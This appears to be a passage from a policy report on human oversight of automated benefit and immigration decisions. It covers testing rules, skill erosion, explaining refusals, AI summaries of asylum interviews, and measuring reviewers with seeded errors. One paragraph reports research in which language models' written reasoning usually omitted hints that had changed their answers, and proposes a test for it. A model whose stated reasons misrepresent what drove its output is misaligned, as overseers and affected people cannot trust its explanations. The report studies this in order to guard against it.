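The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to begin testing with the legislation, test again after every modification and keep monitoring for as long as the system is in use. Lawyers should therefore work out the right answers to a set of test cases from the statute, without looking at the business rules. DEWR could have tested the case of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turns up in the afternoon. From April 2022, the right answer was that an officer decides whether to cancel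 the payment. The software would have failed this test on the first day, because it would have cancelled the payment itself.

A change in the law may affect more than one part of the software. If the legislature raised the savings limit, the benefits office could search its register for section 14. It might find rule 12, the website calculator and a standard letter that mentions €10,000. The person responsible for each would have to change it or sign a note explaining why it could stay the same. Duggan reports that DEWR and Services Australia have now agreed a protocol on who does what when legislation changes.

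The office should also test whether it can switch a rule off. In September 2024, DEWR paused cancellations for people who had not got back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The system still cancelled 45 more people's payments. DEWR told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes caused this.

Somebody has to be responsible for the whole path from the statute to the outcome. Deloitte found that nobody at DEWR had this role. Policy staff and lawyers relied on each other's knowledge, and they needed someone whose job was to ask both groups. The benefits office should name one official, and a deputy in case that person leaves. Neither has to be able to read code, but both need access to people who can, and the authority to suspend a rule.

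Every few months, an auditor can give this official five randomly chosen past outcomes, at least one of them several years old. Within two working days, the official should be able to explain what the software did in each case, which legal ground the outcome rested on and why that ground applied to the person. If the official can't, the auditor should find out whether the data, the software version or the legal source is missing, and have the office start keeping it.

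## Keeping staff able to decide a case without the system

Records of rules and data help only staff who can recognise a mistake in them, as the reviewer did with rule 12. An office can lose that ability even if its records are perfect. Experienced staff may forget how to do work the software now does, new staff may never learn it, and the last people who knew it may leave.

### How an accounting firm lost a skill

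*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe whose accountants tracked how clients' buildings, machinery and other long-term assets lost value. The country's accounting and tax rules treat this loss differently, so the accountants had to calculate it twice and track the difference from year to year. In 2008 the firm bought fixed-rule software that did this and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The software was very reliable, and the tax office had few questions about its reports.

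In 2015 the firm's managers decided to replace the old software with a general accounting system that could not do this work. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of figures, because the accountants had not realised that the old software had been recording them. Consultants from the software company had to trace and correct the errors.

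One accountant who had done the task for years now felt unsure how to do it. Two others had joined around when the software arrived and had never learned the details. One of them often stopped listening during internal training because the software had already worked everything out. The firm had relied on one "key user" to attend outside courses and tell the others what had changed. That person disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

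The software's reports were correct, so managers had not noticed that staff had lost the skill. An agency that relies on errors to reveal such a loss may therefore miss it for years. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching for earlier signs: whether staff know what steps the software carries out, keep up with the law, and check results before sending them. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where a number in a tax report came from, the accountant said it came from the software's report. A manager in a benefits office should be worried if staff explain a refusal the same way.

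The firm recovered as its accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual, worked backwards from old client files, attended compulsory courses and wrote their own manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software. A benefits office that took as long could make many wrong decisions in the meantime.

The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves. They described the change from memory, and nobody had tested them before and after. Like benefits reviewers, the accountants applied complicated, changing law to records and remained responsible for the result. However, they had almost stopped doing the task, whereas a reviewer who spends 40 minutes on a file still practises much of it. A reviewer who signs after a one-minute glance is closer to the accountants' position.

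### Doctors working without their AI

Researchers in medicine have measured how well doctors work without AI after it has been introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of those done in the three months after.

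A drop of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of it, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences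 between patients, neither group's results had changed significantly from before to after, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

The trial could have missed a modest change, because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case their unaided skill had little reason to decline.

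The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients in the months when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have been looking less carefully rather than forgetting how to look. A benefits office would resemble the Polish centres, because its reviewers would use the system on most days and only occasionally decide a case without it. Regular practice without the system might quickly restore a reviewer's attention, but a reviewer who has forgotten the law needs to be taught it again.

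### Learning the job with the answer on the screen

Staff who join after an agency adopts the software have no earlier skill to fall back on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on how people learn in this position. 52 programmers were given two tasks that required a code library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

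The programmers with the assistant scored about four points lower on average, out of 27, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the other programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Agencies also want reviewers to find errors, so a newcomer who only sees finished results may miss the most useful part of the training.

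Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged less than 40%, while those who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it averaged at least 65%. But each group had only two to seven people, and they had chosen their own approach, so the keener learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what people would remember a year later.

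Other trials show that AI can help people learn. Fan (2026) reviews them in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In one trial of about 1,000 secondary school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had practised with no chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved a great deal. Fan concludes that the evidence does not establish whether AI improves or weakens skills across the population as a whole. For agencies, the trials suggest letting new staff attempt a case before they see the system's answer.

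At a 2024 seminar of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the UK government on ethics, experts worried about who would check AI in the future. They said that trainees in law, surgery and audit used to learn on routine tasks that AI now does (*Artificial Intelligence Seminar*, 2024). This was opinion rather than measurement, but benefits offices have the same difficulty. If the software handles every simple claim, a newcomer's first case may be a self-employed applicant with three bank accounts.

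Ordinary staff turnover can also leave an office unable to decide claims by hand, even if no individual forgets how. If two of the hypothetical office's 20 reviewers leave each year, the longest-serving first, and their replacements have never decided a claim by hand, then after ten years nobody in the office will have done the job without the software.

### The missing evidence on caseworkers

No published study appears to have tracked caseworkers' ability to decide or explain cases before and after automation. The closest is Martin's *Making tax and social security decisions* (2017), which examines the skills of UK civil servants who decide tax and benefit claims. Martin found that "lean" working, a management method that standardises tasks to remove waste, had significantly affected those skills. But the evidence comes from trade union members and representatives in two departments, and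 the cause was lean working, not AI.

Most research on automation in welfare offices does not examine whether staff lose the ability to decide cases without the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* examines how working conditions shape front-line staff's capacity to oversee automated decisions. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) argues from examples in US state and local government that AI can devalue workers' skills and make their jobs more stressful. But a tool can make a skill less valued at work without making workers worse at it, so neither source establishes whether staff lose the ability.

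It is therefore plausible but unproven that automation reduces caseworkers' ability to explain decisions, and nobody knows how fast. The accounting firm is the best guide, since its staff also worked with law and records. The colonoscopy studies measure how well people spot something on a moving image, which is less like reading a tenancy agreement. The programmers spent only about an hour learning something new, so their results apply to a newcomer's first days rather than a career.

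In some offices, staff who struggle to decide cases unaided may never have had that skill, so an agency should not assume that the software caused the problem. The caseworkers tested in Los Angeles answered only 49% of questions about benefits correctly without help.

### Skills an office can afford to lose

People give up skills when a tool does the work better, and this is often sensible. Few benefits officers need to add up a year's wages by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that keeping an obsolete skill wastes time that staff could spend learning something useful. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that automation had made decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driver permits more efficient, but criticised the agencies' control and follow-up. Staff can use the time saved on simple claims to help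 people with complicated ones.

Even the accounting firm's story partly supports this view. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's software produced accurate reports for seven years and that the accounting manager still considered such software highly beneficial. The manager thought complacency had caught the team off guard. The firm might reasonably have accepted some lost skill in return for seven years of saved work. But its clients and the tax office questioned its figures, and it could call its supplier for help, whereas a claimant whom an agency's software wrongly refuses may not know that anything is wrong.

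What the accountants most needed was to know that someone had to record the depreciation differences. They could have left the calculation itself to a spreadsheet. An agency can similarly let staff forget how to calculate an amount if they still know which amounts the law requires and would notice that one was missing. Benefits reviewers can probably do without mental arithmetic, the current payment rates and the codes for each type of claim. They cannot do without the ability to:

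- find out the facts, including what to ask a claimant and which document would settle a doubt
- read a legal provision and apply it to those facts without first seeing how the software applied it
- name the main steps between an application and a decision, so that they notice when the software skips one
- weigh someone's circumstances where the law leaves room for discretion, as with hardship payments.

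Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that some of this judgment can never be reduced to rules. In one of their military examples, a targeting system correctly identifies an enemy combatant but misses a reason not to attack. Their argument is philosophical and concerns machine-learned systems whose workings users cannot see. In benefits, programmers could often add the missing consideration to the software once they knew about it, as with joint accounts, but staff would still have to notice it first by looking at a case and asking whether the result makes sense.

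### A practice programme

Airlines faced this problem earlier, since pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it. Bainbridge warned of the same effect in 1983. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and to let pilots do it on ordinary flights when the workload is low. The FAA recognised that occasional simulator sessions may not be enough.

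A benefits office can copy the principle, but it has to add feedback. A pilot knows at once when a landing is bad, but a reviewer who misreads a tenancy agreement may never find out and could practise the same mistake for years. The reviewer therefore needs to compare each practice decision with the software's result and discuss any difference with a colleague, since either the reviewer or the software could be wrong.

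The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* supports most parts of such a programme. It includes periodic tests of staff working without the system, rotation between tasks, training exercises based on known failures, and an up-to-date list of the competences each role requires. The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool, and does not say how often staff should practise or show that any of these measures preserves skill.

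Every month, each reviewer decides a few real applications before seeing the system's output. The office sends no decision until the reviewer has compared the two results and resolved any difference, so the practice does not put claimants at risk. The cases must include both awards and refusals, because reviewers who were given only refusals would know the system's answer before opening the file.

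**Training on known failures.** Reviewers practice on past cases that the software got wrong, such as those involving joint accounts, mixed with similar cases it got right. If they saw only the failures, they might learn to distrust all of the software's results. The office should update the exercises whenever the software changes, because old lessons can mislead. For instance, after programmers fix rule 12, a reviewer who still treats every joint account as an error will waste time.

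Under rotation, reviewers spend part of the year answering phone calls, handling objections or deciding hardship requests, where they hear from people whose circumstances the software did not anticipate. Rotation also spreads knowledge, so the office does not lose it when one person leaves. After its difficulties, the accounting firm expected know-how to come from the whole team, with the team leader as a last resort. A benefits office could require at least three people to be able to explain each rule for refusing or stopping a payment, and have departing staff work through difficult cases with their successors.

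New staff first decide a set number of cases without the software, starting with simple ones, and write down the facts and legal ground for each. An experienced colleague shows them the software's result and the entry in the rule register only after they have done this. The software can be useful because it provides an immediate second answer, but 5% of its outcomes are wrong, so the colleague has to check any case where the two answers differ. If the office has no experienced staff left, it may have to borrow someone from another agency or bring back someone who has retired.

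Some staff will see this as pointless, like the accountant who stopped listening in training. Before its difficulties, the accounting firm only encouraged most of its accountants to attend courses, but it made attendance compulsory afterwards. Managers can help convince staff that practice is useful by using current cases and telling them when their decisions lead to corrections in the software.

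### What the programme would cost

The hypothetical office would have 3,000 hours a year left for training and practice, or 150 per reviewer, if it reviewed every refusal and the sample of awards in full and had other staff decide the hardship requests.

An unaided decision takes an hour, as it did before automation. But if the practice cases come from the refusals and awards that reviewers would have checked anyway, the office has already budgeted 40 minutes for each, so practice adds only 20 minutes per case. The table assumes that each of the 20 reviewers makes 75 unaided decisions a year, or about three every two weeks, and that two new reviewers join each year.

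| Activity | How the hours add up | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided decisions | 1,500 cases, 20 extra minutes each | 500 |
| Comparing results and discussing differences | 1,500 cases, 10 minutes each | 250 |
| Training on known failures | 12 hours for each reviewer, plus 60 hours to prepare the cases | 300 |
| Rotation to calls, objections or hardship requests | 60 hours for each reviewer | 1,200 |
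| New staff deciding by hand | 300 cases, 50 extra minutes each, plus 30 minutes of a colleague's time | 400 |
| Reserve for illness and busy periods | | 350 |
| **Total** | | **3,000** |

Rotation takes the most staff time, though reviewers still do useful work while they are away. If the office runs short of hours, it could halve the rotation before it cuts the decisions staff make without the system. Above all, it should protect the time for new staff, because they have not yet learned the skill that experienced reviewers may be able to recover after neglecting it.

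Staff could instead use the 3,000 hours to review another 4,500 awards. About 190 of these would be wrong, and reviewers who detect 25% of errors would correct 48. The office also makes 2,400 wrong refusals, so the programme would correct as many errors if it raised the detection rate for refusals from 25% to 27%, or prevented a two-point fall. This is a small effect, but nobody has shown that practice produces it in a benefits office.

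Practice also prepares staff for a day when the software fails or a court rules against it. But the office receives about 2,300 applications a week, and its 20 reviewers could decide only about 580 by hand, even if they did nothing else. The office should therefore settle in advance which claims staff would decide first, such as those from people with no other income, and whether the other applicants would receive provisional payments.

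## Explaining the outcome to the person affected

Staff who can work out why a claim failed still have to explain the reasons to the claimant in a way that lets her check and respond to them. They may give her an accurate explanation that is too technical for her to use, or a readable one that is untrue.

### What the Court of Justice requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the firm gave her a simple explanation that did not fit the refusal. It said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

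In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the real assessment differed from the score CK received, the firm had to explain the difference. The Court held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

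CK would struggle to check whether such a short explanation was true. An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought she needed the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a year of other scores for comparison. The Court did not require all of this. A firm that claims trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Claimants may therefore have to rely on someone else to test the explanation.

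The ruling covers automated decisions by public agencies as well as companies. It concerns what the software did with a person's data, so an agency that complies may still have to tell that person the legal ground for the decision.

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation. Three mainly concern the individual case: the reasons for the decision, the data behind it, and who is responsible and can arrange a human review. The other three mostly concern the system, namely its fairness, its safety and performance, and its impact on people. An agency could publish most of the information about the system once and keep its letters to the people affected short.

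If a person was meaningfully involved, the ICO also expects the agency to explain how and why that person reached their judgment with the AI's help. Only the reviewer can honestly supply this explanation. For an automated decision, the agency should tell the claimant that no person judged her case, rather than falsely claim that "we have carefully considered your application". It should also name a team that can trace the outcome and change it.

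### Two letters about one refusal

Suppose the reviewer at the hypothetical benefits office cannot reach the woman with the joint account by phone and has to decide on what is in the file. The office might send her this:

> Unfortunately, your savings are too high for you to qualify under the current rules. You can appeal within 30 days.

Or it might send this:

> I have refused your application because your savings appear to be above the €10,000 limit.
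>
> On 3 June your bank reported a balance of €12,000 in your joint account. Our software counted all of it as yours and proposed a refusal.
>
> Section 14 excludes people if "savings belonging to the applicant" exceed €10,000.
>
> Your mother's name is also on the account. I counted the full balance because I have no evidence that any of the money is hers. I phoned you on 5 and 6 June but could not reach you.
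>
> If at least €2,000 of the money is your mother's, your savings are within the limit. Please send me bank statements that show what she paid in. If you qualify, we will pay you from the date you applied. You can also appeal to the tribunal within 30 days, whether or not you write to me first.
>
> [Reviewer's name and direct phone number]

| Question | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
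| What did the system do? | Almost nothing: savings "too high" | The balance, its source and date, and how the software counted it |
| What legal ground does the outcome rest on? | "The current rules" | Section 14 and its wording |
| Why does that ground apply to this person? | Nothing | The reviewer had no evidence of the mother's share |

The woman could appeal after either letter, but the second points her to the fact that matters. After the first, she might waste her appeal disputing the bank balance, which is correct.

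The €2,000 figure is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested, but giving it without the legal ground would be risky. If the office told her only that she would have qualified with €2,000 less, she might spend the money or move it to another account, when all she needs is proof of whose it is.

A dishonest applicant can also learn from a detailed letter what to claim. Asking for bank statements reduces this risk. An agency may be justified in not revealing how it selects cases for fraud checks, but it cannot fairly withhold its reason for refusing someone.

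The office can fill in most of the second letter from its decision record, but the reviewer has to write the paragraph about the mother because no record of the software's steps contains it.

### Trust and the ability to object

The ICO hopes explanations will both increase people's confidence and help them challenge decisions. These aims can conflict. CK's favourable score might have reassured her about the firm, but it contained nothing for her to dispute.

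In experiments published in 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested how explaining an algorithm's reasons and making the algorithm open to inspection affected trust. Participants read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation increased their trust more than openness to inspection did, but the effects differed between the two situations. The experiments measured how trustworthy the decision seemed, so they do not show whether people could spot a wrong one.

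An agency should care more about the second result, because a persuasive letter about a wrong refusal does harm. The benefits office could test its letters cheaply by telling volunteers that €5,000 of the money is their mother's, giving one letter to half of them and the other letter to the rest, and asking what they would send in reply. If most readers of a letter do not mention the mother, the office should rewrite it.

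### Summaries that replace part of the file

Language models can now summarise a file for the person who decides the case and then draft the reasons for the decision. An error in the summary can therefore end up in the letter to the person affected, even if the reviewer acts in good faith.

For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people about AI in UK public services. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if she had not read the text, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. The story is second-hand and lacks detail. The same interviewee said that more than a thousand people a month used ChatGPT on the council's network, so managers may not know which documents a model helped to write.

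The UK Home Office routinely uses AI to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. In the samples compared, their decisions were about as good as those of colleagues without the tool.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the pilot tested only summaries that specialists had already checked, after removing the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even then, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, though only 26 people answered the survey. The summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from, so caseworkers who doubted a detail had to search for the passage.

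All asylum caseworkers have had the summarising tool since April 2026. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the 203 summaries checked failed a first assessment. Of the 56 that went to a second stage, 30 failed again, which is 15% of the whole sample.

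Open Rights Group, which wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, contrasts these rates with the pilot's 9%. However, the pilot may have used different standards. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that a summary now fails if it scores badly for factual consistency or does not help orient the caseworker. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on this cannot make it fail. The live failure rate may therefore understate omissions. Both tools run on GPT-4o, an older model, and a newer one might do better.

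The Home Office's main defence is that people decide the claims. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) calls the summarising tool an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim. Ministers also say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reading the transcript, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This slightly overstates the point, since caseworkers who already know what a claim is about may read faster without skipping anything. But the Home Office relied on caseworkers' own logs, which do not show whether they read faster or read less.

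Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that AI produced one. If the summary left out a woman's account of her brother's arrest, she would notice if she could read it, but the caseworker might not. An outside check may follow. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

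### Reasons that did not match the file

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter said that her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the duties in the letter were not hers. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, quoting the Toronto Star, says they included "wiring and assembling control circuits". A disclaimer told Adé that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision.

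The applicant's lawyer believes that the AI made up the duties. Moving2Canada (2026) instead reports that the letter referred to a completely different occupation code from the one on her application. A person could have made that mistake. On either account, the officer's check failed, because comparing the letter with her application would have exposed the error.

Another Canadian case shows why nobody should assume that AI caused an error in a decision. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a tribunal took away a man's refugee status, relying partly on a quotation that it attributed to a Federal Court ruling but that appears in none of the court's rulings. Judge Angus Grant sent the case back in November 2026. Grant would have overlooked a missing citation for a real ruling, but this quotation appeared to settle the central question,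 whether criminal harassment was a "serious" crime. Nobody showed that the tribunal had used AI, which it forbids its members to do when they write decisions, although the invented quotation looks like a typical language-model error. The man's own lawyer attributes the mistake to carelessness.

Using software to prepare reasons does not in itself make a Canadian decision unlawful. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) describe Chinook, a tool that helps officers organise files and prepare reasons. Courts still accept such tools where an officer remains responsible for the final decision, according to Law360 Canada. The immigration department (IRCC) now sends officers' decision notes with refusal letters, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The notes could show applicants what the officer relied on,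 provided the officer wrote them while deciding rather than generating them afterwards.

### Why a fluent reason may be the wrong one

Suppose the benefits office gives a language model the woman's file, tells it that she was refused, and asks for a letter explaining why. The model writes something that fits the file and the outcome, and may give her missing tenancy agreement as the reason. She sends the agreement, but nothing changes, because the software refused her over her savings. The letter described her file accurately but gave the wrong reason for the refusal. The model could probably have written an equally convincing letter explaining an award from the same file.

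The office can avoid this by giving the model the decision record and the reviewer's grounds, so that it only has to put known reasons into plain words. The model may still add or omit something, but the reviewer can check its explanation against the record.

The problem is harder if the model also recommended the outcome, because there is no list of applied rules. Staff can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may not match what influenced the recommendation. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked for cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages should not be applied to a tool bought today. An agency can run a similar test by changing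 one fact in a file, such as the applicant's nationality. If the recommendation changes and the stated reasons never mention nationality, the agency cannot use those reasons in a letter to the applicant.

Officials also write reasons after the decision when they accept a risk score and then look through the file for grounds to support it, so banning language models would not end the practice.

### What AI drafting could improve

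Many refusal letters resemble the first one above, and a reviewer with a queue of cases has little time to write one like the second. A model could draft the letter from the reviewer's notes and the decision record, explain section 14 in simpler words, or translate the letter. These are good uses because the reasons already exist and the model only has to express them.

Caputo argues that government has become so complex that courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand it, and that their usual remedy, more procedure and paperwork, has made this worse. In Caputo's example, changing one number in a US air quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo suggests that AI could translate technical material and help outsiders question a large record with little effort, so that they could test an agency's evidence and assumptions rather than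 only confirm that the paperwork exists.

An adviser helping someone challenge a benefits decision can use a model to search a 300-page file for evidence that the agency overlooked. The adviser can check each passage the model finds, so a false lead wastes a few minutes. A false statement in an agency's refusal is more serious, because the person may lose the money she needs for rent.

Models can also compare case notes with the goals in families' service plans. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tried this with a large Canadian child welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. The tools could help staff notice where a case had progressed or drifted from its plan, but they failed to detect developments that required a social worker's judgment, which is where staff most wanted help. The language model was Llama 3.1, an older model, so this limit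 may have changed.

### Grounds first, draft second

An agency can keep much of this benefit with a simple rule. Before seeing any draft, the reviewer records the decisive facts, the legal provision, and why it applies to this person. They then read the draft and remove every sentence they could not defend to the applicant or a tribunal by pointing to the file or the law. If the remaining sentences do not support a refusal, the reviewer has to reconsider the decision as well as the letter.

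Reviewers at the benefits office already spend two minutes writing a note on each savings refusal, and this note can serve as the record of grounds. Suppose that writing a full letter takes ten minutes and checking a draft takes four. For 24,000 letters a year, checking drafts instead of writing letters would save 2,400 hours. Spending only one minute on each draft would save another 1,200 hours, and managers may be tempted to ask reviewers to do so.

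The rule would probably have prevented both Canadian errors, because it would have required Adé's officer to find the control circuits in her application and the tribunal member to produce the court ruling. The rule works whether a person or a model wrote the sentence, so the agency does not need to find out which.

The rule works less well when a reviewer has already seen the system's recommendation and records grounds to fit it. Where time allows, reviewers should also note the main facts before they see the recommendation. The rule cannot apply to automated decisions, which have no reviewer. For those, the office should use fixed wording that its lawyers have approved for each decision rule, filled in with details from the decision record.

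Omissions are the most serious gap, because a reviewer can defend every sentence of a summary that leaves out the brother's arrest. The reviewer would find the omission by reading the full transcript, but this would take up some of the time the summary was meant to save. The agency could also send the summary to the applicant before deciding and ask what is missing. This would take some days and might require a translation. In asylum cases, the delay is worth it because a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger.

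## Measuring whether review is real

The easiest way for an agency to show that its reviewers are working is to report how often they change the system's output, which its files already record. But this rate doesn't show whether they changed the right cases. The EDPS's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), cites an external audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, which found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the software was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers may have corrected every error, or they may have changed 5% of cases more or less at random and corrected hardly any.

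### What the override rate leaves out

The result of a review depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. Then:

- override rate = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)*·f*
- rate of wrong final decisions = *e·*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*·f*

The first formula adds the errors reviewers fix to the correct outputs they wrongly change. The second adds the errors they miss to the errors they introduce. Suppose two offices each handle 120,000 cases a year, and staff review every case.

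| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| System error rate (*e*) | 5% | 2.5% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 30% | 100% |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden (*f*) | 1% | 0% |
| Override rate | 2.45% | 2.5% |
| Overrides a year | 2,940 | 3,000 |
| Wrong final decisions a year | 5,340 | 0 |

In Office A, the system gets 6,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 1,800 of them and miss the other 4,200. They also turn 1,140 correct outputs into wrong decisions, so review reduces the number of errors by only 660. Office B's reviewers correct every error, yet the two offices have almost the same override rate.

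The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether review is any good. The Polish advisers' override rate of 0.58% was suspicious mainly because of what they said about their workload and their supervisors. A sudden change in the rate is still a useful warning. If overrides halve in a month and nobody has changed the software, a manager should find out why.

Better measurements take staff time, but an agency may have a legal reason to make them. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London Councils, suggests that UK data protection law gives organisations an active duty to train human reviewers and assess the quality of their work.

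### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An agency can estimate the detection rate by seeding errors. Someone outside the review team copies closed cases, alters them so that the system's output is wrong, and places them in the queue, blocking any letter or payment that would follow. If Office A's reviewers catch 30 of 100 seeded errors, the detection rate is 30%, plus or minus about 9 percentage points (the 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100)). That margin is small enough to distinguish Office A from Office B, but too large to detect whether a training course raised the rate from 30% to 35%. Halving the margin requires four times as many seeded errors.

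Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat, and learns at once whether it was a test image. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the technique for checked baggage in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The EDPS now recommends it as a model for keeping reviewers of automated decisions alert.

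*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest analysis. It covers 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats also caught more of the real objects that testers tried to smuggle through, so the scores are useful. But they overstate how well screeners detect real objects, since screeners caught 79% of those and a higher share of the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may recognise pictures they have seen before.

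A benefits office would have the same problem if its seeded errors were too obvious. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that detection depends on how easy the errors are to spot as well as on the reviewer's ability. A reviewer who notices that someone typed €120,000 instead of €12,000 might still miss a joint account. The office should therefore seed copies of errors it has found in real cases, including wrong awards, and stop using the ones that nearly everyone catches.

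The airport data also show how many tests are needed to judge one person. With about 100 projected images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider 70% enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 80% took an average of 214 images per screener. At that rate, a benefits office with 20 reviewers would need 4,280 seeded errors, which would take more than 2,800 hours to review at 40 minutes each. The office should measure its reviewers as a group and leave individual scores out of appraisals.

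Seeded errors can also show when reviewers' attention drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected fewer projected threats after only ten minutes. An office could compare results from the first and last hours of the day before setting the length of review shifts.

*Human review*, part of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audit toolkit, proposes a different test called "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. An agency could use this to find out whether reviewers hold to a justified objection under pressure. It should tell reviewers beforehand that such tests happen, and tell them afterwards which case was a test. Otherwise, they may stop trusting the information they get in real cases.

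### Deciding a random sample afresh

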